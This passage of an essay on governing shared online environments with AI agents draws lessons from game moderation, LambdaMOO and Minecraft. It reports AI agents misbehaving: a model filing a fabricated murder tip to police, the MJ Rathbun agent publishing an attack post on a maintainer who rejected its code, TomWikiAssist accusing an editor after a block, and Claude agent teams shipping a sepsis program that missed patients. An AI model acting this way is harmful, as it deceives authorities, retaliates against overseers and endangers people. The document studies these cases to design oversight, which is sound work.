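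The tip went to the spam folder and never reached investigators. ABC News notes that officials did not explain why, so the filtering may have been luck. None of Ye and Steinhardt's methods for weighing reporters would have helped, because the model left the name and contact fields empty and the police had no earlier reports from it to judge.

Police have good reason to accept anonymous tips, because witnesses may be afraid. The operator of a shared environment can hide a reporter's name from the accused and still record which account and deployer filed the report. It can also require each report to identify a specific event in the server's log. The model in Philadelphia could not have met that requirement, because it had not observed any event. If an agent needs to report something outside the log, such as a threat on another platform, the operator could ask for a copy of the message.

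Anthropic did not discover until 28 September that its AI model had sent a fake murder tip to Philadelphia police, and it told the police on 7 October. The department called the two-month delay "unacceptable". The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that by then Anthropic had shut down the automated process and added a validation step for future tests. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found the tip in their records only after Anthropic called.

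An operator should require deployers to disclose false reports by their agents within a fixed time, such as two days after finding out. In this case, the police would have heard a week earlier. But most of the delay came from the 72 days in which Anthropic didn't know what its own model had sent. Automatically sending deployers a receipt for every report their agents file would shorten that period and cost the operator almost nothing.

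## Choosing penalties and repairing damage

Once an operator has confirmed a violation, it has to prevent a repeat and undo as much of the damage as it can. Online games usually try to prevent repeats with escalating penalties: a warning, muting, reduced privileges, a separate pool for offenders, suspension and finally a permanent ban. Nearly all the evidence on these penalties concerns people. Quick and clearly explained penalties seem to work better on them than long ones, but an AI agent may not remember its penalty.

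### Warnings and explanations

In League of Legends, Riot Games at first told banned players only what kind of behaviour they were banned for, and 50% of them were punished again within three months, according to Scientific American's *Can a Video Game Company Tame Toxic Behavior?* Riot then sent "reform cards", which showed players their chat logs and the Tribunal's judgement, and reoffending fell to 30%. The cards could take a month to arrive. When software gave feedback within 5 to 10 minutes of the offence, reoffending fell to 8%.

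These are Riot's own figures, and the groups probably differed in more than the feedback they got. Players reached the Tribunal only after several hundred reports, while software that acts within minutes can also catch people who rarely misbehave and would have stopped anyway. Dot Esports' *Most League of Legends players aren't a**holes* reports a smaller effect for the reform cards, with negative chat falling by up to 10% after a ban. Both results can be true, because a player can insult people almost as often as before and still avoid another punishment.

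*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (2022) offers better evidence of cause and effect. It examined software that scores comments and deletes those above a threshold. First-time offenders also got a warning, and repeat offenders could not post for 24 hours. Comments just above and just below the threshold are nearly alike, so any later difference between their writers probably comes from the penalty. Both groups of offenders broke the rules less afterwards, and the effect on first-time offenders was still about as large after four weeks. Repeat offenders also posted less, which may explain part of their improvement.

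A good explanation is short. *Who, Why, and How* (2026) studied how people react when moderators remove their posts and explain why. Longer messages were associated with more resistance, and the association was over four times as strong for harmful or low-quality posts as for problems with an account. When an agent breaks a rule, the operator could, within minutes, send its deployer the rule, the time of the violation, and the log entries that show it.

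### Muting and reduced privileges

Riot limits how many messages some offenders can send in each match, so they have to choose between helping their team and insulting it. It has also barred offenders from ranked matches, which determine a player's standing, until they behaved better in other matches. The share of ranked matches with severe abuse, such as death threats or racism, then fell by 47% to 0.8%, according to Rock Paper Shotgun's *LoL*. The share of matches with moderate negativity fell from an eighth to a tenth.

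Some of that drop must have come from containment, since Riot had removed the offenders from the matches it was measuring. The figures don't show how many of them reformed, but the remaining players benefited either way. An operator can restrict agents just as narrowly. For example, an agent that has posted false listings in a market could lose the right to sell but still buy.

### Pools of offenders

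Players often ask game companies to make offenders play only with each other. Riot Games' *Ask Riot* (2017) calls this a "prisoner's island" and rejects it because Riot wants offenders to have a real chance to reform. Rock Paper Shotgun reports that Riot's designers also thought putting offenders together did nothing to improve their behaviour. They preferred to let a few offenders into unranked matches where nearly everyone else behaved well.

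Valve puts offenders in its game Dota 2 into a separate matchmaking pool. According to Steam Support, they have to play up to five matches there without earning items or seasonal rewards, and anyone who teams up with them joins the pool too. Further offences add matches or bring a ban from all matches. Valve overlooks an occasional abandoned match because connections fail, and the same allowance is sensible for agents.

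Some players cheated their way out of their penalty. The journalist Patrick Bonifacio describes a trick that made a player's hero so strong that matches ended quickly, and players repeated it until they had served their penalty. In Deadlock, another Valve game, a player complained in *Possible Low Priority System Bug / Endless LP Queue Cycle* that other offenders kept reporting him, which added matches to his penalty. One complaint proves little, but a pool of agents that file false reports could easily have the same problem.

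A pool can be worthwhile even if nobody in it improves, because it keeps the offenders away from everyone else. An operator that puts agents in a pool should release them after they pass the operator's own tests, and should ignore how well they do against other offenders.

### Suspensions and bans

Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2019), in *Trajectories of Blocked Community Members*, followed 6,026 Wikipedia editors after their first temporary block, for offences such as personal attacks and edit warring. Moderators blocked 15.4% of them again within a week and 38.5% within six months. (The paper's introduction gives 18% for six months, but that can't be right if, as the paper also reports, 52.3% eventually reoffended and half of those did so within 32 days.)

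Wikipedia editors reoffended about as often after blocks of more than a day as after shorter ones. But 30% of those given longer blocks left the site within a month, compared with 24% of those given shorter ones. Moderators presumably gave longer blocks to worse offenders, so longer blocks may deter more than this comparison suggests. Even so, these results give an operator little reason to start with a long suspension.

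Editors who apologised reoffended less, and those who challenged the block reoffended more. Editors whose block a moderator shortened on appeal were also much more likely to reform, although the typical reduction was only 22 hours. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil think they reformed because they felt fairly treated, but moderators may also be good at spotting people who would have reformed anyway. Neither explanation applies well to agents, which can produce a convincing apology without having changed. A deployer's account of what went wrong and how they fixed it is better evidence of reform.

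A permanently banned player may lose everything bought through the account, as *Punishment and Its Discontents* notes. Valve has given some Dota 2 players 20-year bans, calling the players "too big of a tax on the rest of the community" in a statement quoted in PCGamesN's *Valve issues 20-year Dota 2 bans*. But a ban only works against someone who can't easily return. Jagex's *A Message Regarding Bug Abuse* (2021) reports that the RuneScape developer had banned at least 48 accounts belonging to one player by July of that year. Varney argued in The Escapist that bans provoke griefers into opening new accounts, and that keeping them busy in a prison like the one proposed for Age of Conan would be better. The game's developers never built the prison, so nobody knows whether it would have worked.

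Riot has moved towards lighter penalties. Its lead designer says that severe punishments took days to arrive and did not reduce disruptive behaviour, according to Simulation Daily. He puts the chance that a player is disruptive after a penalty at under 10% if the penalty is light and comes quickly, and the player is told the exact offence.

### CCP's penalties for automated play

CCP made a similar change in EVE Online. It had been banning players for 30 days the first time it caught them using software to play for them, and had given them more than two chances. It cut the first ban to three days and made the second permanent, according to PC Gamer's *EVE Online devs reveal harsher punishments for botters*. CCP said it wanted to end the behaviour more than to punish it, and that an otherwise ordinary player could often learn from a short ban. It could still ban a serious offender permanently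 the first time.

Many players mistakenly thought CCP had become more lenient, as did PC Gamer before it corrected its article. But a three-day ban is a small loss. If CCP catches a bot after 60 days of mining, the owner loses about 5% of the bot's time to the ban, compared with a third under the old penalty. Most of the deterrence has to come from the threat of losing the account next time, which works only if CCP is likely to catch the bot again. Players complained that CCP ignored their reports, and somebody leaked a recording of the leader of EVE's largest alliance telling members not to report each other.

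CCP had banned more than 1,800 accounts in the January before the change, mostly for automated mining. One well-known player blamed the game's design, arguing that mining is so dull that people would rather let a program do it. Making mining more interesting might have reduced botting more than either penalty.

### Penalties for agents that don't remember them

The owner of a mining script might learn from a three-day ban, but the script won't. An AI agent that keeps no memory between sessions won't learn from a penalty either. The operator can contain the agent and still deter its deployer, who remembers the penalty and can change the agent's instructions.

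Suppose such an agent breaks a rule once in every 10 days it is active. With a three-day suspension after each violation, it is active for 10 days out of 13 and commits about 2.3 violations a month instead of three. With a 30-day suspension, it is active for 10 days out of 40 and commits 0.75 a month. Unlike on Wikipedia, the longer suspension reduces the harm, but only by keeping the agent away, which cuts its useful work by the same share. Fixing the agent would end the violations without losing any of that work. A suspension should therefore last until the deployer has shown that the fault is gone.

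| Penalty | Effect on an agent without memory | Effect on its deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | None after the session ends | A cheap chance to fix the problem |
| Muting | Stops messages but not other actions | Small, unless the agent's job is to talk |
| Lower rate limit | Slows any further harm | Less work done per day |
| Pool of offenders | Protects everyone outside the pool | Worse partners and opponents |
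| Suspension | Stops all harm until it ends | Lost income, and more if it covers all the deployer's agents |
| Ban | Stops all harm through that account | Loss of the account's record and perhaps a deposit |

Deterrence also fails if the deployer isn't paying attention. The operator can get around this by keeping an agent suspended until the deployer replies. Even a deployer who never reads messages will then notice that the agent has stopped working.

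### Johnson's ladder and quarantine

Johnson designed a ladder of penalties for agents that contribute to a shared knowledge base. It begins with a warning, then limits how fast the agent can act, then suspends some of its privileges, and ends with a ban. Bad content is treated as less serious than coordinated manipulation or abuse of the system. The rate limit comes early because an agent can otherwise contribute with almost no effort. Slowing it down makes harmful behaviour harder even if the agent doesn't know about the penalty. At the higher levels, the system also notifies the deployer, who can pause the agent, fix it and restart it.

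Agents that seem to be malfunctioning go into quarantine instead. Their votes count for less and their contributions go to the back of the review queue, but the agents don't move up the ladder. A deployer who knows that an agent is faulty can ask for quarantine. Quarantine has a time limit so that a broken agent can't waste reviewers' time forever. An agent that still hasn't been repaired by then faces the ordinary penalties.

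Johnson uses the pattern of errors to tell malfunction from malice. Badly formatted entries, duplicate submissions and random votes suggest a fault. An agent that consistently votes against good entries and for bad ones is more likely to be malicious. This is a reasonable first test, but some software faults produce very regular errors, and an attacker could add a few random ones to be treated more leniently. The operator should also check whether anyone gained from the errors and whether they began just after an update.

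Johnson's simulation never tested these penalties. In 30 runs of each scenario, no agent collected enough violations to trigger even the first one, and switching the penalties off did not change the results. His tables nevertheless show 3.3% of honest agents and 6.8% of faulty agents receiving a penalty at the second level or above. That contradicts his account, so an operator shouldn't treat those numbers as false positive rates.

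He suggests that the thresholds may have been too lenient, or that low reputation scores had already taken away the offenders' influence. He keeps the ladder mainly because Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources, found that graduated penalties help people keep cooperating. Her finding is a decent reason to try the ladder on deployers, but it is little evidence of how agents would respond.

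### A market flooded with duplicate orders

Suppose an agent buys stock for a shop through an online market. At 9:00 its deployer installs an update, and the agent stops recognising order confirmations and keeps resending the same orders. The market allows each deployer ten orders a minute.

1. **Rate limit and warning.** By 9:20 the agent has placed 200 orders. The server detects the copies, cuts the limit to one order a minute, and warns the deployer.
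2. **Quarantine.** Ten more duplicates arrive by 9:30, so the server holds all further orders until the deployer confirms them. The copies began right after the update, cover everything the shop buys and leave it owing money for goods it doesn't need. All of this suggests a fault, so the operator records no violation and gives the deployer 48 hours.
3. **Return.** That afternoon the deployer goes back to the old version. The agent places 20 test orders without a duplicate, and the operator lifts the quarantine.
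4. **Suspension if needed.** If the deployer had not replied within 48 hours, the operator would have suspended the agent and recorded a violation. If the deployer had claimed to fix the fault and it came back, the operator would have suspended every agent running the same version and taken part of the deposit.

The operator would have skipped the quarantine if the logs had shown something more suspicious, such as the agent reserving a rival's entire supply of one product and cancelling each order just before payment was due.

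The operator still has to repair the damage. Of the 210 orders, 202 were duplicates. The operator cancels 170 that no seller has accepted, and sellers agree to cancel another 22. An automated warehouse has already shipped the last ten, and returning them costs $8 each, so the operator pays the sellers $80 from the deployer's deposit. The deployer pays for the accident even though it gets no penalty, because otherwise the sellers would bear the cost. The sellers may also have turned customers away while their stock appeared to be sold, and that loss is much harder to estimate.

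### What rollback can and can't repair

Minecraft server owners often install logging software such as CoreProtect, which records who placed or broke each block, where and when. When somebody finds a wrecked house, a moderator looks up the missing blocks to see who removed them. The moderator can then roll back only that player's changes, within a chosen area and period, and can undo the rollback if it was a mistake.

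Without such a log, the owner has to restore a backup of the whole world. If a griefer destroys 40 hours of work and 100 innocent players have each built for an hour since the last backup, restoring that backup recovers 40 hours of work but erases 100. Even a selective rollback can hurt bystanders if somebody has already repaired the damage or built something else in the same place. The operator should preview the result and ask the people affected before going ahead.

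The log also has to go back far enough. Nobody detected the agents' edits on DseWiki until about two months after the last one, so a log that kept only the last 30 days would no longer have contained them. Volunteers who reverse thousands of such edits have to check any page that somebody has improved since, or they will delete good work along with the bad.

Completed trades are harder to reverse. Two RuneScape players crashed parts of the game to duplicate valuable items, some of which they sold for real money. Jagex says it reversed the effects as best it could. In such cases, an operator may have to choose between taking an item from an innocent buyer and leaving a duplicate in the economy.

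When the operator can't undo the harm, it may be able to compensate the victims. Riot can't replay a match that a cheater ruined, but it returns the ranking points players lost in it. Riot Games' */dev* reports refunds of more than 700,000 points to over 30,000 players in the first weeks, or about 23 points each. According to Simulation Daily, Riot also gives refunds to people who reported an offender before Riot acted. These refunds reward them for reporting as well as making up for the loss.

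Neither method helps much with leaked information. An operator can replace a stolen password, but it can't delete copies of a private message from other people's computers. A quick response matters most in such cases. Jagex promises not to penalise anyone who quickly reports a bug they stumble on, though reporting a bug doesn't excuse having exploited it. The same promise to deployers would encourage them to report faults that their agents find.

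### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the charting software matplotlib, rejected a contribution from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. The project requires a human to be involved in new code, and the volunteers had reserved this task for beginners to learn from. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written about him (Willison, 2026). In the post, it accused Shambaugh of prejudice and told him to judge the code instead of the coder.

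The agent later apologised, but it left the post online and kept contributing to other projects. Its deployer eventually came forward anonymously. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh reports that the deployer claimed to have been running a social experiment, mostly by sending the agent replies of five to ten words. When the agent mentioned the angry reactions, the deployer told it to act more professionally but did nothing else, and the agent ran for six more days.

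The agent's instructions called it a programming god and told it not to back down when it was right, but they also told it not to be nasty and contained no order to attack anyone. The agent could edit these instructions, and the deployer didn't know when some of the more combative lines had appeared. According to the instructions, the agent started each session fresh and relied on its files for memory. An agent with this kind of memory might remember a penalty and avoid another, but it might equally record a grudge against the moderator.

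Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the deployer ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person pretended to be an agent. Which of these happened affects how severe the penalty should be. In the first two cases, though, the deployer could have stopped the agent and taken the post down within hours.

Much of the harm could not be repaired. About a quarter of the online comments that Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, generally from people who had followed a link straight to its post. The news site Ars Technica then published an article with quotations that an AI tool had invented and attributed to him. It retracted the article, but the false quotations had already spread. The maintainers would have rejected the agent's code anyway, because they later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth having.

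The philosopher Seth Lazar has compared running an agent to keeping a dog on a leash. A dog's owner is responsible for a bite even without having ordered it, and people accept a loose dog only if it reliably obeys. An operator could likewise let most agents post unattended but require the deployer of one that has attacked somebody to approve each post in advance. To do this, the operator must know who the deployer is. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* lists the deployer as unknown, and the deployer had switched between several companies' models so that no single company could see everything the agent did.

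Retaliation is a risk whenever an operator enforces a rule. TomWikiAssist accused an editor of harassment after being blocked, and banned Screeps players attacked the game's servers. Operators can protect moderators by sending penalty notices from a shared account, to both the agent and its deployer, without naming who made the decision. They should treat an attack on a moderator as a separate, more serious violation, even if it happens on another website. Disputing a penalty through the proper channel isn't retaliation, and operators shouldn't punish a deployer for it.

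Shambaugh asked the deployer to shut the agent down, and it stopped being active on GitHub. He also asked GitHub not to delete the agent's account, so that a public record of its actions would remain.

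## Deciding who makes the rules and hears appeals

An operator that writes the rules, judges each case and hears the appeals has nobody to correct its mistakes. Participants could correct some of those mistakes, but they disagree with each other, and a few will vote for whatever suits them. The best-documented attempt to share power between an operator and its participants took place in the 1990s in LambdaMOO, the text-based world where Mr. Bungle lost his account and came back under a new name.

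### The assault and the meeting

When LambdaMOO opened in 1990, its administrators, called wizards, set the rules, settled quarrels and occasionally destroyed an offender's character. The work grew beyond what they could handle. In December 1992, according to Stanford University's *The History of LambdaMoo*, the wizards announced that they would stop intervening in social matters and do only technical work, but they set up nothing to replace their old role.

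Mr. Bungle's attack came about four months later, as The Village Voice's *A Rape in Cyberspace* (1993) recounts. He used a "voodoo doll", a program that displayed actions as if other people's characters had performed them. In front of a crowd in LambdaMOO's busiest room, he made several characters appear to take part in violent sexual acts. Somebody threw him out, but he continued from elsewhere until an experienced player trapped his character in a cage. The victims could have blocked his text from their own screens, but everyone else would still have read it.

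One victim asked LambdaMOO's wizards to delete Mr. Bungle's account. Within a day, about 50 players had publicly agreed with her and a dozen or so had objected. But LambdaMOO had no rule against what he had done, and no way to find out what most of its more than 1,000 residents wanted. On the third evening, up to 30 people met and argued for almost three hours about whether to delete him and how to make that more than a lynching. Mr. Bungle came and said he had been trying out a psychological device, with no consequences for his real life. People left without deciding anything. A wizard called JoeFeedback, who had said little all evening, then deleted the account on his own.

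The wizards had given up their authority but kept their technical powers, so one of them could still settle the matter without a rule, a vote or an appeal. Even players who agreed with JoeFeedback had no assurance that the next wizard to act alone would be as careful. An operator that wants to hand over a decision should therefore have the new arrangement working before it withdraws.

### Petitions, ballots and arbitrators

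Pavel Curtis, who had created LambdaMOO, was away during all this. When he returned he set up a system of petitions and ballots. Most players found little to object to, though some anarchists grumbled that he was imposing democracy like a dictator. The legal scholar Jennifer Mnookin explains how it worked in a chapter of Ludlow's *Crypto Anarchy, Cyberstates, and Pirate Utopias* (2001):

1. Any player whose character was at least 30 days old could write a petition for a change that needed the wizards' technical powers.
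2. Once ten players had signed it, a wizard checked whether it was a suitable subject, precise, feasible, safe for the software and legal. The wizard's opinion of the idea was not supposed to count.
3. If enough other players then signed, the petition went to a vote lasting two weeks.
4. It passed only if the votes in favour outnumbered those against by at least two to one.

Players had passed 44 ballots by February 1996. One let experienced players eject a misbehaving guest for an hour. Another created a system of volunteer arbitrators, open to anyone who had been a member for four months. The two sides in a dispute agreed on an arbitrator or were assigned one at random. Arbitrators could reduce an offender's powers, destroy his objects, order community service, ban him temporarily or delete him. The other arbitrators could overturn a decision by voting against it, but neither side had a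 right of appeal.

Mr. Bungle had meanwhile returned as Dr. Jest, for which he needed only a new internet account. A petition to delete him again quickly gathered 52 signatures, but it had not reached a ballot when The Village Voice published its article that December. Stivale (1997) reports in *help manners* that Dr. Jest then began another campaign of abuse. One of his targets started a dispute, which ended in his expulsion even though he refused to recognise the process. Arbitration had removed him when the meeting could not, though he could presumably have registered a third time.

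Anyone could comment on an open dispute, and the comments made some penalties lighter and others harsher. In one case, the arbitrator first proposed revealing which site an offender was connecting from, then settled on restricting his character for two months. In another case against the same person, a temporary ban became permanent. One arbitrator resigned because he didn't want to defer to a crowd when only he had heard both sides. Comments can supply missing facts, but an operator should collect them before anybody proposes a penalty.

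The worst failure was a case in 1994 against a player called SamIAm. The arbitrator thought the accusations too sensitive to publish, and a stand-in brought the case for accusers who stayed anonymous. One of them complained to the administrator of SamIAm's computer system at work, who made him stop using LambdaMOO. He therefore could not defend himself when the arbitrator suspended him for six months. Stivale was on friendly terms with SamIAm, and a wizard later denied that there had been any secret procedure. But Stivale says the public record contains no specific charges from the arbitrator, and without them nobody could tell whether six months was fair.

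### Whether LambdaMOO needed formal law

Each arbitrator's decision applied only to the two people involved and set no precedent. Players never settled, for example, whether LambdaMOO's guide to manners was enforceable or only advice, so they had the same argument in one harassment case after another.

Mnookin divides the players who wanted change into formalizers and resisters. The formalizers proposed a bill of rights and an elected review board that would interpret the rules and hear complaints about the wizards. Both proposals won a majority but fell short of the two-to-one margin needed to pass. The resisters thought the formalizers had forgotten they were playing a game. One of their ballots, which narrowly lost, would have let players settle disputes by hitting each other with virtual plastic bats, with a day's banishment for anyone who was hit often enough.

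Mnookin sees this as a disagreement about what LambdaMOO was. The formalizers saw having a legal system as proof that they belonged to a real community. Some resisters objected, more practically, that writing the existing rules into a constitution would make it harder to try anything else.

Almost everyone disliked LambdaMOO's arbitration system, yet it survived because neither side could get two-thirds of the vote. A high threshold protects minorities but also keeps bad rules in place. An operator could let a simple majority adopt a new rule for a three-month trial and require two-thirds to make it permanent. LambdaMOO's players argued about whether the review board would work, and a trial would have let them find out.

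### The administrators return

On 16 May 1996 the wizards took back the right to make social decisions. They said that the line between technical and social matters had never been clear, and that they had been making some social decisions all along. They were right, because a wizard who turned a petition into working code had to decide what its words meant.

| Ballot | For | Against | In favour |
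|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend expulsion for virtual rape | 541 | 379 | 59% |
| Forbid disputes based only on what someone said | 269 | 337 | 44% |
| Settle disputes with plastic bats | 345 | 376 | 48% |
| Accept the wizards' return to power (1996) | 321 | 111 | 74% |
| Shut LambdaMOO down (1997) | 95 | 1,406 | 6% |

The vote to accept the wizards' return was a weaker endorsement than it looks. Another 272 voters abstained, and some players said there was no point in refusing consent to people who could do as they liked. Others were tired of the quarrels. The wizards had also promised to close LambdaMOO if a simple majority ever asked for it. A vote on closure in March 1997 drew the largest turnout in LambdaMOO's history. Players clearly wanted to keep LambdaMOO open, whatever they thought of its government.

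Whoever controls the server can always overrule a vote. An operator should say so at the start and list the decisions it reserves for itself, such as those involving security or legal risk. Players would probably have resented the wizards' return less if the wizards had never promised to stay out.

Councils also need a clearly defined purpose. MediaMOO, a sister world for media researchers, had a council that advised the administrator on whom to admit, with each member representing at least 15 participants. Nobody had defined what else the council was for, and according to Stivale, this vagueness helped to end it.

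### Rules and roles on larger servers

LambdaMOO is only one case, but Minecraft offers thousands, because each server has its own administrator, who starts with complete control and almost no rules. Administrators can add rules by installing plugins, small programs that can, for example, ban players temporarily or lock their storage chests. *Emergence of integrated institutions in a large population of self-governing communities* (Frey and Sumner, 2018) compares 5,216 amateur-run servers, using data from late 2014 to late 2016. It measures a server's success by the size of its core group, the players who came back at least once a week for four weeks in a row. Most servers did badly, and fewer than 5% had a core group of more than four players.

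Servers meant for more players had more governance plugins, particularly ones that dealt with bad behaviour, saved computing power or memory, or gave the administrator extra powers. Among larger servers, those with more governance plugins tended to have larger core groups, as did those with more rules about computing resources.

Frey and Sumner conclude that communities benefit from a strong administrator, but their results don't support this well. Plugins that strengthened the administrator were more common on larger servers but were not significantly associated with success.

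The study also cannot prove that rules make a community grow, because nobody assigned the rules at random. An administrator may add plugins because a growing crowd causes more trouble. Frey and Sumner also suggest that a charismatic leader might both attract players and work harder at governing them. They measured size by the maximum number of players that the administrator chose to allow at once, so part of the pattern may only mean that ambitious administrators install more plugins. The study left out servers that closed within a month, and some of those may have driven everyone away with too many rules.

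Minecraft players can also easily leave a badly run server, which gives administrators a reason to govern well. Leaving is harder for a deployer who has paid a deposit and spent a year building a good record. The more an operator relies on deposits and reputation to control agents, the more it owes their deployers a fair hearing.

### Agents as voters

An operator could poll thousands of agents in a minute but might learn very little from the result. In Emergence World, a proposal needed 70% approval to pass. The Claude agents voted in favour 98% of the time across 58 proposals, casting only about seven votes that weren't in favour. Akkil and colleagues call this a rubber stamp. They consider the approval rates in three of the other worlds, between 55% and 85%, healthier, although the right figure depends on how good the proposals were. Agents may also vote against their own interests. One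 called Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal, and a deployer would not want its agent to do the same in a market.

Elections also attract extra accounts. In February 2026, players of the online trading game Prosperous Universe were holding elections on two planets that might shape policy for a whole region. *Rules Are Rules*, by Michi, one of the game's developers, describes many new accounts that somebody had created only to vote. Michi deleted them, but a second wave, apparently created by software, followed over the weekend. The developers deleted 126 accounts, which also removed their votes. Somebody had also offered other players real money for their votes. The game's rules allow only human players, with one account each, but the developers still had to find and remove the extra accounts during the elections.

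Each deployer should therefore get one vote, however many agents it runs. If people also use the environment, they should vote too, since they have to live with the agents. The operator should close the list of voters before it announces the question, so that nobody can register just to influence the result. Bribery is harder to stop, because even if the operator hides how each person voted, a voter can still show a buyer a screenshot.

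### Agents as judges

A panel helps most when its members make different mistakes. If five judges are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority will be right 94% of the time. If the five are copies of one model that always make the same mistakes, the panel will be right 80% of the time, like a single judge, but its unanimous verdicts will make it look far more reliable. Using models from different companies should help, though they may still share some mistakes.

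Members of a panel can also miss a problem because each expects another to deal with it, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for this in Claude agents. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. They were instructed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose what to sacrifice. Either one agent did the whole job, or a manager divided it among eight programmers.

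The teams sacrificed more patients than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for a team than for a single agent. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and 36 with Opus 4.7, but only about 1 point with Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. An operator therefore can't predict a team's behavior from a single agent's, or from how the same team did on another task.

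Agents in teams tested the finished program less often and were less likely to fix it when they noticed that it would harm patients. In a statistical analysis, these differences accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task but explained the gap in the news task much less clearly. The model that searched the transcripts for this behaviour also had the outcome of each run, which may have influenced its findings.

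Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. What helped most in the sepsis task was making one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system and letting it change anybody's work:

| Arrangement | Gain in cases caught over an ordinary team |
|---|---|
| Written safety requirements | 15 points |
| Single agent | 24 points |
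| Safety lead | 26 points |
| Safety lead and written requirements | 32 points |

These are averages across five models, and the safety lead alone worked unevenly with two of them. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and none of the teams was judging disputes. Still, their advice is easy to follow, and it addresses a problem with LambdaMOO's meeting, which 30 people attended with nobody in charge. For each serious case, an operator can make one person responsible for resolving it and give that person the power to read the logs and suspend the agent.

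### What agents can usefully do

Agents are better suited to work that a person can easily check or reverse. Ye and Steinhardt's simulations showed that even a tiny model can improve decisions about reports. When someone appeals, an agent could compare the penalty notice with the server's log within minutes and summarise the case for whoever decides. It could also cancel a minor penalty by itself if the log plainly shows that the operator penalised the wrong account. It should never reject an appeal, because the deployer would then have no way to reach a person. It also should not cancel a serious penalty, because an offender could write an appeal designed to manipulate the agent.

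Agents can also tell the operator about problems without getting a vote. In May 2026 the developers of SpaceMolt put a language model in charge of each of the game's five empires, with power over taxes, fleets and bounties. SpaceMolt's *Patch Notes* (2026) say that players' agents can petition these rulers to report conditions, ask for help or raise concerns, at most once an hour per empire. The developers add that the rulers have long memories and that pestering them may be unwise.

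Rule by AI emperors would be a poor fit for a market, though it may be fun in a space game. The petitions would work in almost any environment, but the hourly limit should apply to each deployer rather than each account. Otherwise, the player with about 200 agents could send every empire 4,800 petitions a day.

### When outsiders should decide

Some disputes should be settled outside the environment. Mnookin considers treating LambdaMOO as a social club, a village, a separate country or a role-playing game. She prefers the last, because courts leave players mostly free to set the rules of their own games. Under her test, a court should step in only when the harm extends to a real person outside the game, for example when somebody steals another player's code and sells it elsewhere. Distress at what happened to one's character would not count, so Mr. Bungle's victims would have had no case.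 An operator that wants to keep outsiders from intervening needs procedures of its own that work.

In a market, by contrast, agents spend real money, and almost any serious dispute would pass Mnookin's test. The operator should name an independent arbitrator in its terms and say how large a loss must be before either side can go to arbitration. It could also require both sides to try its own appeal procedure first, as Mnookin thought LambdaMOO could have done.

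| Decision | Who makes it | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping an attack in progress | Any moderator on duty | Another person reviews it within a day |
| Changing the rules | The operator, after a vote or comments from deployers and users | The operator publishes its reasons if it overrules a vote |
| Imposing a penalty | A named moderator | Only for breaking a published rule or ignoring a warning |
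| Hearing an appeal | A person who took no part in the penalty | Can't increase the penalty |
| Settling a large loss of real money | An outside arbitrator or a court | Only after an internal appeal |

The first row would have let JoeFeedback act at once, but somebody else would then have had to approve what he did.

### An appeal procedure

The time limits below are suggestions, and a busy market may want shorter ones.

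1. The operator sends the deployer a notice with the rule and its version number, the act, the log entries, the penalty and the way to appeal. It may withhold the name of whoever reported the agent, but never the accusation itself.
2. The deployer has 14 days to appeal. An agent may fill in the form, but the appeal goes ahead only when its deployer confirms it. Somebody who reported a violation may also appeal if the operator did nothing.
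3. The deployer submits the agent's instructions, its own records and a list of recent changes to the model or software. Each side sees the other's evidence, except for details that would identify a reporter or reveal a security hole, which only the reviewer sees.
4. A person who had no part in the penalty decides within seven days, or within two if the suspension has stopped somebody's business. The reviewer can uphold, reduce or cancel the penalty.
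5. The operator publishes the decision and a few sentences of reasons, leaving out people's names. Later reviewers follow earlier decisions or explain why they haven't.

The deployer has to confirm the appeal because an agent can produce endless objections with almost no effort, and only the deployer can promise to change anything. The appeals channel should also be outside the environment, because a blocked account may be unable to file anything inside it, as happened with TomWikiAssist.

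Restrictions needed to prevent further harm should stay in force during an appeal, but the operator should hold any forfeited deposit without spending it. If the appeal succeeds, the operator should return the deposit, restore the agent's reputation score and correct any record it has shared with other platforms. If 50 agents with the same fault receive the same penalty, the reviewer can treat their appeals as one case.

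Human review of appeals is practical if the penalties are reasonably accurate. An operator that penalises 200 agents a month and receives appeals from a quarter of them has 50 appeals to decide. At 45 minutes each, that is about 38 hours, or a week's work for one person. In a small forum, everyone who could hear an appeal may have been involved in the original decision, but two forums could agree to hear each other's appeals.

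## Testing the rules before and after opening

Testing before outsiders join can reveal many mistakes that the operator would otherwise correct one at a time through appeals, after someone has suffered from them. The operator should test the rules, limits, reports and penalties together, because agents will respond to all of them at once.

### Opening in stages

An operator can open in four stages, and go back a stage whenever the results get worse. The numbers here are suggestions.

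| Stage | Who takes part | Move on when |
|---|---|---|
| Closed trial | Agents told to misbehave, and people trying to break the rules | Two weeks pass without a new serious hole |
| Mixed trial | Agents built on several developers' models, doing ordinary tasks | Harm stays below a limit set in advance, over many separate runs |
| Small public opening | About 20 known deployers, with low caps | Harm stays below the limit for four weeks, and moderators keep up with reports |
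| Growth | Twice as many deployers at each step | The small opening's conditions hold again after each step |

In the closed trial, the operator could tell one agent to file false reports, another to return after a ban, and a third to flood the message channel. The platform behind Emergence World can also stage shocks such as a sudden shortage. Akkil and colleagues suggest watching whether the damage spreads and how the other agents recover.

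The mixed trial needs long runs, because an agent's behavior depends on what has already happened to it. For this reason, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) calls simulation the "workhorse of pre-deployment testing" for groups of agents. The operator can't know which models deployers will bring, so it should vary the mixture from run to run. It should also keep the share of bad agents realistic, since a report system looks far more accurate when half the agents are guilty than when 1% are.

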